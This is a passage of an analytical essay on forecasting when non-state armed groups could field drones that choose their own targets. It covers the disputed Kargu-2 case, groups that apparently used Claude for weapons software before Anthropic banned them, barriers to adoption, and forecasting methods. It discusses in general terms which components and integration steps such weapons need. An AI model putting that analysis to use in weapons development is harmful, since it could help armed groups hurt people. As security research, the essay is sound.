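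News stories soon went further than the panel, presenting this as the first time a drone had hunted people on its own. The word "or" in the panel's account leaves it unclear which machines did the hunting, and "remotely engaged" suggests that an operator was involved. The panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone after choosing the target itself. STM's chief executive later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, but the company had also advertised it as able to operate autonomously or manually.

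Wreckage could not settle that argument, because a Kargu-2 contains the same parts whether a person or a program picked the target. The difference may be one setting in software that the explosion destroys. In video from the ground, a drone's dive looks much the same in every mode, and the drone's own footage may show a box around a vehicle without showing whether a person or the program put it there. A missing radio signal is ambiguous too, because jamming could have cut the link after a person had chosen the target.

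A missing antenna is limited evidence that a drone was autonomous. In an invented example of 100 wrecks, a pilot chose the target in 60 cases, the drone flew to preset coordinates in 35, and software chose the target in 5. The antenna is missing from 20 of the drones on preset courses, 4 of the autonomous ones and 3 of the piloted ones, where the blast destroyed it. Of the 27 wrecks with no antenna, only 4, or about 15%, are autonomous, and most of the others had flown to preset coordinates.

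Suppose investigators then look for target-recognition code in those 27 wrecks. They find it in 2 of the 3 piloted drones, which used it for terminal guidance, in 1 of the 20 on preset courses, and in all 4 autonomous ones. Of the 7 drones with the code, 4 are autonomous, or about 57%. The code is much stronger evidence than the missing antenna, but a wreck with the code and no antenna still has a 43% chance of having been piloted or on a preset course. The result also depends heavily on how common autonomous drones were before the search, which is what forecasters are trying to find out.

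Commodity components make it harder to tell how autonomous a system is, since the same camera, computer and downloadable vision model can be part of a survey drone, a drone with terminal guidance or an autonomous weapon. Builders' statements are not much help, because developers have reason to exaggerate autonomy when looking for customers and to deny it when facing legal questions. Vague terms such as "killer robot" add to the confusion. An article in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, calls the killer robot a concept "prone to hype" and says that nothing close to the machine in *The Terminator* exists in Ukraine, but that doesn't settle whether a drone has picked its own target.

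The best proof would be a flight record of what the camera captured, what the software selected and whether any command arrived from outside, but investigators rarely recover one. The next best evidence is the builders' own working files, which AI companies can now sometimes see. Anthropic points out that governments, UN panels and outside investigators have historically had to piece weapons projects together from recovered hardware and public sources. Both kinds of evidence are incomplete. Anthropic could read what the Russian team intended but never saw a drone, and the investigators who had the drones in Zaporizhzhia had no access to the people who built them.

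### Where the cases stand on the four milestones

The table includes state cases for comparison. "None" means that the project had not reached even a working demonstration of an autonomous weapon.

| Case | Who ran it | What the software chose | Main evidence | Furthest milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemeni guided rocket | A cell with no confirmed sponsor | Nothing, as far as Anthropic reports | Records of work with Claude | None |
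| Russian drone swarm | Probably freelancers | Targets, including people, by design | Records of work with Claude | None |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Both armies | Nothing; a person chooses first | Reporting from the war | None, despite wide use |
| Ukrainian test, 2024 | A Ukrainian developer | Russian soldiers | The developer's announcement | First harmful use, if true |
| Tests in Crimea, 2026 | Ukrainian forces | Targets | A former minister's statement | Working demonstration, if true |
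| Swedish drone, 2026 | A NATO-backed project | A target, with the help of a person's map | A press report | Working demonstration, if the map left a real choice |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Russian forces | An object at a chosen place, by design | Wreckage and code | Probably first harmful use, even if the software made no choice that day |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Forces of the recognised government, with a Turkish weapon | Disputed | A UN panel's report | Unproven |

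Neither of the two non-state projects is known to have injured anyone, so neither counts as a non-state attack with autonomous target selection. To confirm such an attack, investigators would have to show that a non-state group ran the weapon and that software chose the target. Showing that software chose the target was hard even in Zaporizhzhia, where a government had several wrecks and its own experts. It would be harder in a remote part of the Sahel or Myanmar, where an armed group may control the site. An armed drone is easy to recognise, but almost nobody can tell whether software chose its target, so a lack of confirmed autonomous attacks is weaker evidence that none has happened than a lack of confirmed piloted attacks would be.

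The two Russian projects also suggest that a non-state group with a simple enough task could demonstrate a working system well before anyone builds a reliable swarm. The freelancers attempted a coordinated swarm that could distinguish enemy soldiers from friendly ones, and they had not flown it when Anthropic stopped them. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had a far simpler task, because a person had already chosen the place and the software only had to recognise one kind of object there.

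## Why might a group with all the parts still fail, or not try?

A group can own a drone, a small computer and a vision model and still be far from having a dependable autonomous weapon. It has to make the parts work together, learn skills that come only with practice, maintain a supply of parts and people, and get past defences. It also needs a reason to build one when a human pilot or a simpler weapon would do. AI already makes it easier to integrate the parts and gain some of the know-how, but it does much less to secure supplies or give a group a reason to try.

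### Integration and testing

Parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. Andon Labs found this when software from a model that had passed its navigation test flew a drone into a wall. Builders find such faults by running the whole system many times in realistic conditions, which requires machines, time and a place where nobody is watching. The groups that raided Meiktila in Myanmar needed nearly a year to prepare, even with people flying the drones.

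How much testing a weapon needs depends on how reliable it has to be. Suppose a builder wants to be 95% sure that a drone succeeds at least 80% of the time. A drone that falls short of this standard would complete n flights in a row with a probability below 0.8ⁿ, which first drops under 5% at 14 flights. The builder therefore needs 14 successes in a row, and more flights if any of them fails. Being equally sure that the drone works at least half the time takes only five successes in a row. Testing is therefore a much lower barrier for a group that can accept frequent failures than for an army, and a group willing to gamble may hardly test at all.

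Coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and correct software with little supervision, speed up only part of the work. A hypothetical 40-week project might spend 20 weeks on software and 20 on buying, building and flying. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the project takes 22 weeks, and no further gain in coding can bring it below 20. The Yemeni rocket cell used several copies of Claude, and its one known field test still apparently failed. But a group that starts from a finished camera drone has much less to build, so software makes up more of its project and AI shortens the project by a larger proportion.

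### Know-how gained only by practice

Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the mid-1990s, but before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, Osama bin Laden sent commanders and operatives to learn from Hezbollah, whose theology he rejected. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Michael Horowitz, 2010) uses the episode to show that wanting a new method is sometimes not enough. Al-Qaeda lacked tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing something and find hard to write down.

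Groups can also learn from a distance. Hamas copied the suicide vest after reports that Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers had used it, with no training from them. An idea that is simple to carry out can spread through the news, but groups usually need teachers for a complicated operation.

War zones produce skilled people who can teach armed groups. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that armed groups have so far gained "human skill, not AI knowledge" from conflict zones. In one of their examples, Ukraine reportedly sent about 20 experienced operators and about 150 FPV drones to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. According to the same reporting, this help played only a modest role because the group had been making drones since 2019. Kempkey and colleagues also point out that anyone has been able to find bomb-making manuals for decades, yet sophisticated attacks have not become much more common.

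The finding is good evidence about the past, but weaker evidence about the future than it seems. Until recently, armies had very little autonomous targeting to pass on, so its absence from these exchanges is not surprising. Groups can also download software without any fighter travelling, and a study of people moving through war zones would miss that.

AI can replace some of what a teacher does. Kempkey and colleagues note that a model can answer follow-up questions and work out why something went wrong, which a manual cannot do. In Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, Claude helped most where much of the advice online was wrong, which is where a beginner would most want an expert's help. Hands-on teaching is harder to replace. A model can suggest why a drone drifted off course, but somebody has to notice the drift and describe it correctly, and a beginner may not know what to look for.

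### Supply and organisation

Yemen's Houthis have more territory and experience with advanced weapons than almost any other armed group, but they still depend on outsiders. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, has documented more than 800 missile and drone components seized in the Red Sea. According to The National's *Houthis expanding weapons cache with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026), Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis captured 750 tonnes of munitions and hardware last year.

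The Jerusalem Post reports that missile parts for the Houthis came with coded labels showing which missile each part belonged to, using the missiles' Iranian names. The labels probably served as assembly instructions. Investigators concluded that the Houthis can assemble such weapons but still rely on outside supply, and seem to have limited capacity to make advanced missiles and drones themselves.

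Yet the investigators could link only 5% of the components to Iranian production. The components carried the brands of companies in at least 16 countries and territories, although some parts were counterfeit. So much of Iran's contribution was probably integration, the work of choosing parts, matching them and sorting them into kits. DJI had unintentionally done the same work for the Islamic State. A group that bought the same components one by one would still have to work out which ones belonged together.

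The Houthis' dependence on Iran is changing. In 2014 their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, according to The Century Foundation, an American research institute that conducted about 150 interviews and compiled records of nearly 140 seizures. It found that the group now assembles and manufactures many weapons in Yemen, with supplies from Iran and from its own trading networks, which include businessmen in eastern China. Iran is still critical for some key systems. Houthi operatives train in Iran and Lebanon, and Iranian and Hezbollah advisers travel to Yemen.

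In October, *Yemen's Houthis look to build ballistic missiles with more Chinese supplies* (Metz, 2026) reported newer findings from the same British investigators. The Houthis had tried to buy Chinese parts for a version of an Iranian missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. Fabian Hinz, one of their analysts, said that the group's manufacturing ambitions went beyond what people had assumed, and that the parts were so specific that a manufacturer would have needed design information to make them. If the Houthis succeed, they will rely less on Iran for shipments, but they will still need foreign factories and an Iranian design.

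Seized cargo probably exaggerates the Houthis' dependence on outside help, because it doesn't include anything they make at home. The sample is also patchy. The Century Foundation notes that the authorities captured only five ballistic missile motors in the whole war, all in one shipment, though the Houthis had fired hundreds of these missiles. The case shows that organisation and money do not remove the need for outside help with the most demanding weapons. But ballistic missiles are far harder to supply than small drones, so the rising drone prices in Myanmar are a better guide to how a shortage affects a group that relies on commodity components.

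Organisation matters for cheap drones too. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, many groups adopted drone methods like the Islamic State's, while others lagged because they lacked resources. AI can reduce the number of specialists a group has to recruit, pay and keep alive, but it can't get a shipment through a closed border.

### Defences

Defenders can stop a group while it is preparing or when it attacks. Preparation often exposes a plot because it involves other people. Kempkey and colleagues recount the case of Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist who went to Ukraine in 2015 and offered a serviceman €16,000 for weapons and explosives. The serviceman alerted the security service, which let the purchase go ahead under its control and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border in 2016. He had planned 15 attacks during that summer's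 European football championship.

AI removes some of this exposure, since a plotter can get advice without telling another person. It would not have protected Moutaux, who mainly needed a seller. Using a company's model also adds a risk, because the company can detect the plotter, as Anthropic did before banning the Yemeni and Russian teams. An open-weight model running on a private computer avoids that risk but provides weaker help.

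Attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Rossiter (2018), in *Drone usage by militant groups*, expected drones to go through the same cycle of measure and countermeasure as earlier military innovations, and this has since happened in Myanmar. Jamming drove one small group there back to fighting on the ground, but the armies in Ukraine responded to jamming by adding terminal guidance, and a group with good software could do the same. Autonomy lets a drone keep operating when its control link is jammed, but nets, guns or a closed door can still stop it, and the models in Anthropic's weapons tests were still easy to mislead with a false satellite signal.

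### Having no reason to try

Terrorist groups have mostly preferred methods they know will work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), Byman and Subrahmanian argue that AI is more likely to strengthen existing methods than to replace them. According to HSToday's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, they reason that groups short of resources choose what is reliable and affordable, such as guns, homemade bombs and vehicles.

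A group that can train pilots has reason to keep using them while piloted drones cost less per success, but its motive to switch can change much faster than the technology. Suppose a piloted drone costs $500 and succeeds two times in five, while an autonomous one costs $800 and succeeds one time in five. Each success costs $1,250 with the piloted drone and $4,000 with the autonomous one, so the group has no financial reason to switch. If the other side then brings in jammers and the piloted drone succeeds only one time in twenty, each of its successes costs $10,000. The autonomous drone, still at $4,000 per success, becomes the better buy even though its software hasn't improved.

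Autonomy has other attractions that this sum leaves out. A few people could launch many drones at once, and nobody would have to stay nearby to fly them. But a weapon that selects its own targets may hit the wrong people. Kempkey and colleagues observe that groups with close ties to local people risk losing recruits and support if they kill indiscriminately. This risk restrains a lone attacker or a cell striking a foreign city much less than an insurgency that depends on nearby villages.

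Better AI makes autonomous weapons easier to build, but it gives a group no new reason to build them if its human pilots already succeed. The absence of confirmed attacks is therefore a poor measure of ability. Some groups probably lack autonomous weapons because they can't build them and others because they don't need them, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

### Horowitz and Cronin on who adopts a weapon

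Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory has two main variables, which are how much money a new weapon or method takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a lot of organisational change. For instance, a group has to recruit differently, and training members to evade capture becomes pointless. Horowitz found that young groups were more likely to adopt it than old ones, whose habits and hierarchies were already set. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA all failed to adopt it in the short and medium term.

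Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, dispute that this evidence supports the theory. Horowitz measured each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if the group had lasted only a year, so the groups he counted as young were those founded recently. Of the 41 groups in his data that adopted suicide bombing, 18 were founded after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the method was already famous. He also assumed that every group was interested in adopting suicide bombing.

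When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of incentive, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. They used the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, on the theory that groups turn to suicide attacks when ordinary attacks fail against a strong opponent. Horowitz objected that this is a poor measure because most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations. The objection is fair, but it does not refute their main point, which is that studies will count groups that did not want a weapon as groups that could not adopt it if they do not account for motive.

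Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American security scholar, starts from the technology instead. Her book *Power to the People* contrasts closed technologies such as nuclear weapons, which states control tightly, with open ones that anyone can get, such as dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. A reviewer for the American Physical Society quotes her list of the qualities a technology needs before terrorists will use it to kill: "accessible; simple to use; transportable; concealable; effective; multiuse". Her list does not include being the best of its kind. In *Roundtable XII-14* (2021), Cronin replies to Law, Avant and colleagues that the book also examines explosives that never caught on as dynamite did, including guncotton and gelignite.

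On supply, War on the Rocks reports that she found the vast majority of 1,291 bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. Supply may not explain all of that pattern, since factories and political violence could both have clustered in industrial regions.

In the roundtable, political scientist Deborah Avant raises a more basic objection, pointing out that nearly all of Cronin's criteria also describe technologies that are good for everyone else. The criteria can therefore rule out weapons that will not spread, but they can't identify which of many handy products will become weapons. The American Physical Society's reviewer adds that Cronin does not make a strong case that terrorists can carry out attacks with the newer technologies.

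Cronin's account fits the timing of the drone record better. Chávez and Swed, in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, found that only groups with higher capacity had drones at first, and that from about 2013 better commercial models made them available to a wide range of militants and criminals. Both Colombia's armed groups, some of them decades old, and Myanmar's new ones took up drones, so the rigidity that Horowitz saw in older groups seems to matter little when the product is easy to use. This is consistent with his theory, which implies that a cheap weapon requiring little reorganisation should spread quickly.

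The same drones were on sale to all armed groups, so accessibility does not explain why only some adopted them. Chávez and Swed compared 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 in *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*. Ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of having a drone programme. Groups were also more likely to adopt drones if Iran sponsored them, if they attacked more intensively, or if they trafficked drugs.

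This supports Horowitz's emphasis on links between groups, but not on the groups' age. It does not prove that the links caused adoption, because well-connected groups may also have had the most fighting to do. The data also end before drone use rose sharply in Mexico, Myanmar, the Sahel and Colombia.

Cronin's criteria give different answers for the hobby drone and for an autonomous weapon that a group has to put together itself.

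| Criterion | Armed hobby drone | Autonomous weapon made from commodity components |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Yes | The parts are, but a working whole is not |
| Simple to use | Yes, with practice | Perhaps, once somebody has built it |
| Transportable and concealable | Yes | Yes, if it is small |
| Effective | Yes, mostly in many small attacks | Unproven outside state programmes |
| Multiuse | Yes | The parts are |

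So Horowitz's account fits better for now. As long as a group has to do the integration itself, the most likely builders are well-connected groups with engineers, money and somewhere to test. If an ordinary product comes to include the difficult part, as DJI's did, Cronin's account will fit better, and adoption could spread to groups with none of those advantages.

### Whether coding agents change the picture

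Kreps (2021), in *Democratizing Harm*, argued much as Cronin did. Because AI was becoming cheap and widely available, she thought it "almost inevitable" that non-state groups would make more use of drones and AI-enabled autonomy. She was right about drones, but five years later there is still no confirmed case of such a group using a weapon that selected its own target. She did not say when she expected her forecast to come true.

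Subrahmanian, a computer scientist, and Byman, a terrorism scholar, write that "AI will not transform terrorism overnight" and expect it mainly to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning. Research on what terrorists have done with AI so far supports them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026, found limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves a group's operational capability. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes adoption as slow and piecemeal. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise their field's habit of portraying extremists as fast and skilful adopters of new technology.

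The best reason to doubt that this will last is that coding agents now supply some of the engineering labour that armed groups have always lacked. Much of the research on terrorists' use of AI concerns people who asked a chatbot for text or advice, whereas the Yemeni cell used Claude to do the work of a software team. Kempkey and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet observed AI-assisted design combined with battlefield experience. The Yemeni cell may come close to this, depending on who its members were.

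Kempkey and colleagues also think agents cannot get past the screening of chemical purchases by themselves, defeat strong physical security or put a device inside a guarded building. The last limit matters less for drones, which can fly over a fence, but the others still apply to any attack that needs explosives.

Both sides could be right, because they are describing different groups. A typical terrorist cell has no engineers and is content with a gun or a car, so coding agents will probably change little for it in the next year or two. They could change a great deal for a group that has one or two competent engineers and needs ten. Both teams that Anthropic caught were of this second kind, and neither was made up of beginners. The first non-state autonomous weapon is therefore more likely to come from a technically minded insurgency facing heavy jamming, or from freelancers working for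 one, than from the kind of cell that most research on terrorism describes.

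## How can the date of a combination be estimated?

A machine that needs all of its parts cannot work until the last of them is good enough, and even then somebody has to make them work together. The date of a working demonstration is therefore

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) + L

The estimated date of a combination is max(T₁, …, Tₙ) + L. T₁ to Tₙ are the dates when each necessary component becomes good enough and a group can get it, max is the latest of those dates, and L is the time integration takes afterwards. Nobody knows these dates in advance, so a forecaster estimates how likely each component is to be ready by a given time and combines the estimates.

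### A worked example

Suppose a group needs a vehicle, a vision model, navigation software that copes with jamming, and software that can search an unfamiliar area. In this example, the components' chances of being ready within two years are invented: 95%, 90%, 60% and 50%, respectively. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them will be ready is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50, or about 26%.

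That is only about half the chance of the weakest part, so a forecaster who looks at that part alone will be too confident. The same mistake is easy to make with dates. If two independent parts each have an even chance of being ready by the end of 2028, the chance that both will be is only 25%. Using the latest of the parts' median dates for the combination therefore gives a date that is too early.

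Substitutes have the opposite effect. If either of two parts can do a job, the job can be done as soon as the first of them is ready. Suppose the group could replace the search software with a cruder program that follows a map drawn by a person, as the Swedish drone did, and that this program has an independent 40% chance of being ready. The chance that neither is ready is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so the chance for that job rises from 50% to 70%, and the chance for the whole system rises from 26% to 36%. A forecaster should therefore list the jobs the system has to do, because a list of the products that do them today leaves out the alternatives.

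Integration also takes time. If it takes a year, all four parts must be ready within one year for the system to work within two. If the chances of the parts being ready within a year are 90%, 80%, 35% and 30%, the chance of a working system within two years falls to about 8%. But builders can start before the last part is ready. A group that has already joined the other three only has to fit the fourth, which might take weeks.

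The delay also varies between groups, and the fastest group determines the date of the first demonstration. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of finishing within a year of the last part's arrival, there would be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one would finish in that time. The system's spread to many groups depends on how long a typical group takes, so it could come years later even if every group can get the same parts.

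### Components that advance together

The 26% in the example assumes that the components are independent, which real components are not. Without that assumption, the four percentages allow any answer from 0 to 50%. The upper limit is 50% because the system can't be more likely to be ready than its least likely part. The lower limit is zero because the four chances of not being ready (5%, 10%, 40% and 50%) add up to more than 100%, so at least one part could be missing in every possible outcome.

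The true figure is more likely to be above 26% than below it, because better coding models would help with both the navigation software and the search software. Suppose AI progress has an even chance of being fast or slow. If it is fast, the two programs have chances of 90% and 80%, and if it is slow, 30% and 20%. Their average chances are still 60% and 50%, but the chance of having both rises from 30% to 39%, and the chance of having the whole system rises from 26% to 33%.

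A substitute is less valuable, though, when it depends on the same advances as the part it would replace. If the cruder search program needs the same breakthrough as the better one, both will probably be missing at the same time. Parts that are each ready can also fail to work together. For example, a better vision model may need a computer too heavy for the drone.

In their study of AI and smaller wars, Kempkey and colleagues warn against a related mistake. Their accounts of arms races and terrorism both include the spread of AI capability, so treating the two as separate risks counts that trend twice. They list such shared causes but do not estimate their effect. A forecaster of combinations can account for that effect by estimating each component under fast and slow AI progress and averaging the results, as in the example above.

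### From a working system to people being hurt

A system may exist without hurting anyone. Suppose 40 groups can use it, each has a 5% chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is 40 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.2 a year. If attacks occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

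Combined with the first calculation, this gives a chance of about 26% × 18%, or 5%, that the system exists after two years and hurts somebody in the third, even if the 40 groups could finish integration as soon as the parts were ready. A forecaster could therefore expect a demonstration fairly soon and still think an attack unlikely in any particular year.

Kempkey and colleagues use the same structure for catastrophic terrorism, with one more factor:

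expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often groups try, the success rate is the share of attempts that work, and severity is the harm done by a successful attempt. The formula works equally well for smaller attacks. If each success in the invented example injured ten people, the expected harm would be two injured people a year, although nobody would be hurt in about 82% of years.

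Estimating the factors separately shows which ones a given change affects. Kempkey and colleagues judge that skills brought back from war zones are unlikely to make groups attempt more attacks, but likely to make their attempts succeed more often. They consider a rise due to AI help with planning, in either the attempt rate or the success rate, a "realistic possibility" now and likely in future. They see less reason to expect more severe attacks, because it is still hard to get materials and reach a target.

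These ratings can't go straight into the formula because they express confidence that a factor will rise, but not how far. "Likely to rise" could describe an increase in the example's success rate from 10% to 11%, which would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 18% to 20%, or an increase to 40%, which would raise it to 55%. The ratings also don't forecast when armed groups will get sufficiently capable AI, which is what the first formula is for.

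Multiplying fixed rates also ignores how people behave. Groups attempt attacks partly because they expect them to work, so a higher success rate will probably raise the attempt rate. One success can also attract imitators. If many groups rely on the same teacher or supplier, successes will tend to come in clusters. The average could still be 0.2 successes a year, but more years would have none, so the chance of at least one in a given year would be below 18%.

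### What price trends can tell

The model needs a date for each component, and for parts that mainly have to become cheaper, the record of past prices is the natural place to look. In 1936 an engineer named Wright published a study of the cost of making aircraft. Others generalised his finding into Wright's law, which states that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

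c = a × y^(−α)

Here c is the cost of one unit, y is the total number made so far, a is a constant, and α measures how fast the cost falls. The resulting line is called an experience curve. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a typical α of 0.32, so each doubling of y cuts the cost by 20%. A part that cost $500 after 100,000 units would cost $400 after 200,000 and $320 after 400,000.

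The general form of Moore's law is simpler because it assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. It often gives the same answer as Wright's law. For example, if total production doubles every year, a cost that falls 20% with each doubling also falls 20% a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law forecast only slightly better, and that when one law was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. A forecaster therefore gains little by checking one against the other.

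Knowing how wrong such forecasts tend to be is more useful. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) took 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, used a few years of each one's costs to predict later costs, and compared the predictions with what happened. They made 6,391 such forecasts, looking at most 20 years ahead.

Their model treats cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady trend plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. The expected squared error then grows with the horizon in proportion to

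τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast. The second comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong, a mistake that grows every year. With five yearly changes to learn from, the expression is 1.2 for one year ahead and 30 for ten years ahead. That is 25 times as large, and since the expression describes squared error, the typical error is five times as large. With 16 yearly changes, it is about four times as large.

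The squared errors in the real data grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by a similar one. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress was also somewhat slower than forecast.

Their example forecast was for solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. They predicted that the price would probably keep falling, but gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, which a single predicted price would not have shown.

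Two features of the study should make forecasters of AI components more cautious. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster partway through that record wouldn't have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond also found that the fastest-improving technologies were the least predictable. DNA sequencing had both the steepest fall in cost and the largest shocks.

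An error in forecasting a part's price also makes the forecast date wrong. If a hypothetical part costs $1,000, its price halves every two years, and a group can pay $250, the forecast is that the group can afford the part in four years. If the price in year four is twice the forecast, the group has to wait about two more years. If it is half the forecast, the group could already afford the part about two years earlier. The same percentage error in price shifts the date less when the price falls quickly.

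Price trends are of limited use for dating the combination, however, because most of the hardware is already cheap. They also reflect what manufacturers can do, while a group under blockade may face rising prices, as Myanmar's resistance did. Most groups lack working software, and the record of its progress is short and uneven. In Playground's index of robot control, a year at the pace before September 2026 would multiply the leading system's odds of beating a 2024 model by about 5. A year at the pace since then would multiply them by about 1,350. Farmer and Lafond found that breaks in a trend were not large or common enough to prevent forecasting, but they had decades of data for some technologies. A few months of faster progress is too little data to tell whether the trend has changed permanently.

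### Why interdependent parts improve slowly

Changing one part of a robot often means changing others. A heavier camera shortens a drone's flight time, and moving the camera can produce images unlike those the vision model was trained on. McNerney and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of how these dependencies affect progress.

In the model, a technology has n components, and changing one also changes d − 1 others. In each attempt at improvement, the designers pick a component at random and draw new random costs for it and the others it affects. They keep the change only if the total cost of those components falls.

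Links between components slow progress because several random changes have to turn out well together. Suppose new costs can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If a lone component now costs 0.1, an attempt has a one in ten chance of lowering its cost. If three linked components cost 0.1 each, an attempt changes all three costs, and the new ones must add up to less than 0.3. The probability is 0.3³ ÷ 6, or about one in 220.

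McNerney and colleagues show that, after many attempts, cost follows a curve like Wright's, with the number of attempts in place of the number of units made and

α = 1 / (γ × d*)

Here γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component, and d* is the design complexity, which equals d when every component affects the same number of parts. If γ is 1 and the components aren't linked, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If they are linked in clusters of three, doubling the attempts only lowers the cost to about 80% of its previous level, which matches the typical experience curve. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate, so a machine with many loosely connected parts can improve faster than one with a few tightly connected ones.

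If coding agents let a builder make ten times as many attempts, cost in the model falls to 10% of its starting level for unlinked parts, but only to about 46% for parts linked in clusters of three. Faster trial and error therefore helps least when the parts are most interdependent. Flight tests would reduce the gain further, because agents can't speed them up much.

In real designs, some parts have many links and others have few, so the component that is hardest to improve sets the long-run pace. If several components are equally slow, their gains average out and progress looks steady, but if only one is slow, the design can go a long time without improving and then improve suddenly when someone improves that component. A forecaster who sees no progress for a year should find out whether one part is responsible before concluding that the goal is far off. The last missing sub-task in Drone-Bench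 was such a case.

The model is limited because engineers don't change parts at random, and falling cost is only a rough proxy for a machine starting to work. It also treats the links between parts as fixed, although good engineers remove them. For example, a standard connection between a camera and a computer lets someone replace either without redesigning the other. If the model is roughly right, common interfaces and finished products such as DJI's could bring the date forward by more than a similar effort spent on any single part.

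### Choosing a method for each part of the estimate

Estimating all the numbers in the two formulas requires more than one method. Extrapolating trends suits components with a long record, but integration times, motives and success rates require other methods.

| Method | Best used for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Dates of components with long, steady records | The trend may break |
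| Historical analogy | Integration time, and the time from first use to spread | Few cases, mostly ones where adoption succeeded |
| Expert elicitation | Attempt rates and other quantities with no record | Experts share assumptions, and few people check their accuracy |
| Forecasting tournaments | Clearly defined events in the next year or two | Little feedback on rare or distant events |

Historical analogy means assuming that a new case will unfold like an earlier one. Armed groups first attacked with hobby drones two to ten years after DJI's Phantom went on sale, and routine use usually followed within a year or two. The time from first attack to routine use is the more useful interval for autonomous systems, though they will need more maintenance and testing than a camera drone. The time from sale to first attack doesn't measure how long integration takes, because the groups bought drones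 that DJI had already integrated.

Expert elicitation means systematically asking specialists for their probabilities, and the results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. In a UN survey that Kempkey and colleagues cite, 44% of 27 experts thought the malicious use of AI for terrorism "very likely", 56% thought it "somewhat likely", and none thought it unlikely. That question was so broad that using a chatbot to write terrorist propaganda would arguably count. A better survey would ask for the chance of each milestone by a specified year and, separately, the chance that each component will be ready by then. If an expert's answers for the components imply a 10% chance for the whole system but the expert gives it 50%, the surveyors can ask about the discrepancy.

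Farmer and Lafond point out that experts can follow one another, rely on the same information or have a stake in the answer. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using expert opinion alongside historical data. Forecasts about armed groups have to rely largely on expert opinion, since no price series shows how many of these groups want an autonomous weapon.

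A pre-mortem is a variation on elicitation in which people imagine that the event has already happened and work out how. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack might occur. It doesn't cover drones, but a pre-mortem would suit them well, because working backwards from an attack tends to expose tasks that a list of components leaves out.

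In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to many defined events and earn scores for accuracy once the outcomes are known. AI models now compete with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in July a model matched "superforecasters", people with outstanding records, on the institute's benchmark. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people.

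These results come mostly from questions that resolve within months. It takes roughly 90 resolved questions to tell whether a forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% or 60% of the time. There aren't that many resolved questions about autonomous attacks by armed groups, and there never will be if such attacks stay rare.

Accurate forecasters can still disagree widely about rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. The institute's panel of human experts had given 2% on a similar question. A forecaster's good record on other subjects does not show which of these figures to believe.

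The institute also asked the models how their forecasts would change if AI improved faster than expected. If progress over the next six months fell in the top quarter of each model's range of possible outcomes, the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Conditional questions would help with drones too. Forecasters who disagree about the chance of an attack by 2030 may agree on the chance if a downloadable model could write all the software. Their dispute would then be about when such a model will appear.

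### Live forecasts and what they would count

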